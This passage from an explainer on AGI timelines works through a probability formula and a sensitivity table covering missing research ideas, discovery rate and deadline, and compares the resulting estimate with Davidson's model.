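With an estimate for each part, the two-question formula gives an overall probability. As an example, take a 20 percent chance that AGI needs no new techniques. If it does need some, assume that five ideas are missing, that the field finds one every five years, and that the deadline is 2056. The chance of finding them in time is then 71 percent, and the total is

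0.2 + 0.8 × 0.71 ≈ 77 percent

These numbers are illustrative, and someone could defend very different ones. The next table shows the new total when each assumption is changed on its own.

| Assumption | In the example | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that no new technique is needed | 20% | 40%: total 83% | 5%: total 73% |
| Number of missing ideas | 5 | 3: total 95% | 10: total 27% |
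| Average time between ideas | 5 years | 2.5 years: total 99% | 10 years: total 35% |
| Deadline | 2056 | 2066: total 92% | 2046: total 50% |
| Time to develop the last idea | None | | 5 years: total 65% |
| Chance that one idea is out of reach | None | | 20%: total 66% |

People argue most about whether the current recipe is enough, but that question makes the smallest difference in the table. Each percentage point added to "none needed" comes out of "needed", most of which would have led to AGI anyway. If the chance of finding the ideas in time is F, each added point raises the total by only 1 − F points, or 0.29 in this example. The question affects the total much more for someone who thinks researchers are unlikely to find what is missing. With F at 10 percent, raising "none needed" from 5 to 40 percent takes the total from about 15 to 46 percent.

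The result depends mostly on how the number of missing ideas compares with the number that researchers can expect to find by the deadline. In the example, they need five and can expect six. If they needed ten, or could expect only three, the total would fall to about a third. Moving the deadline from 2046 to 2066 has a large effect because it doubles the number of ideas they can expect.

Davidson's figures should be compared with the total rather than used as F in the formula, because his model gives the chance of AGI by any route, whether or not an idea is missing. His central assumptions give between 7.5 and 14 percent within 30 years, depending on the kind of trial, which is far below the total of 77 percent. Changing only two assumptions closes the gap, since the total is 13 percent with ten missing ideas and a 5 percent chance that none are needed.
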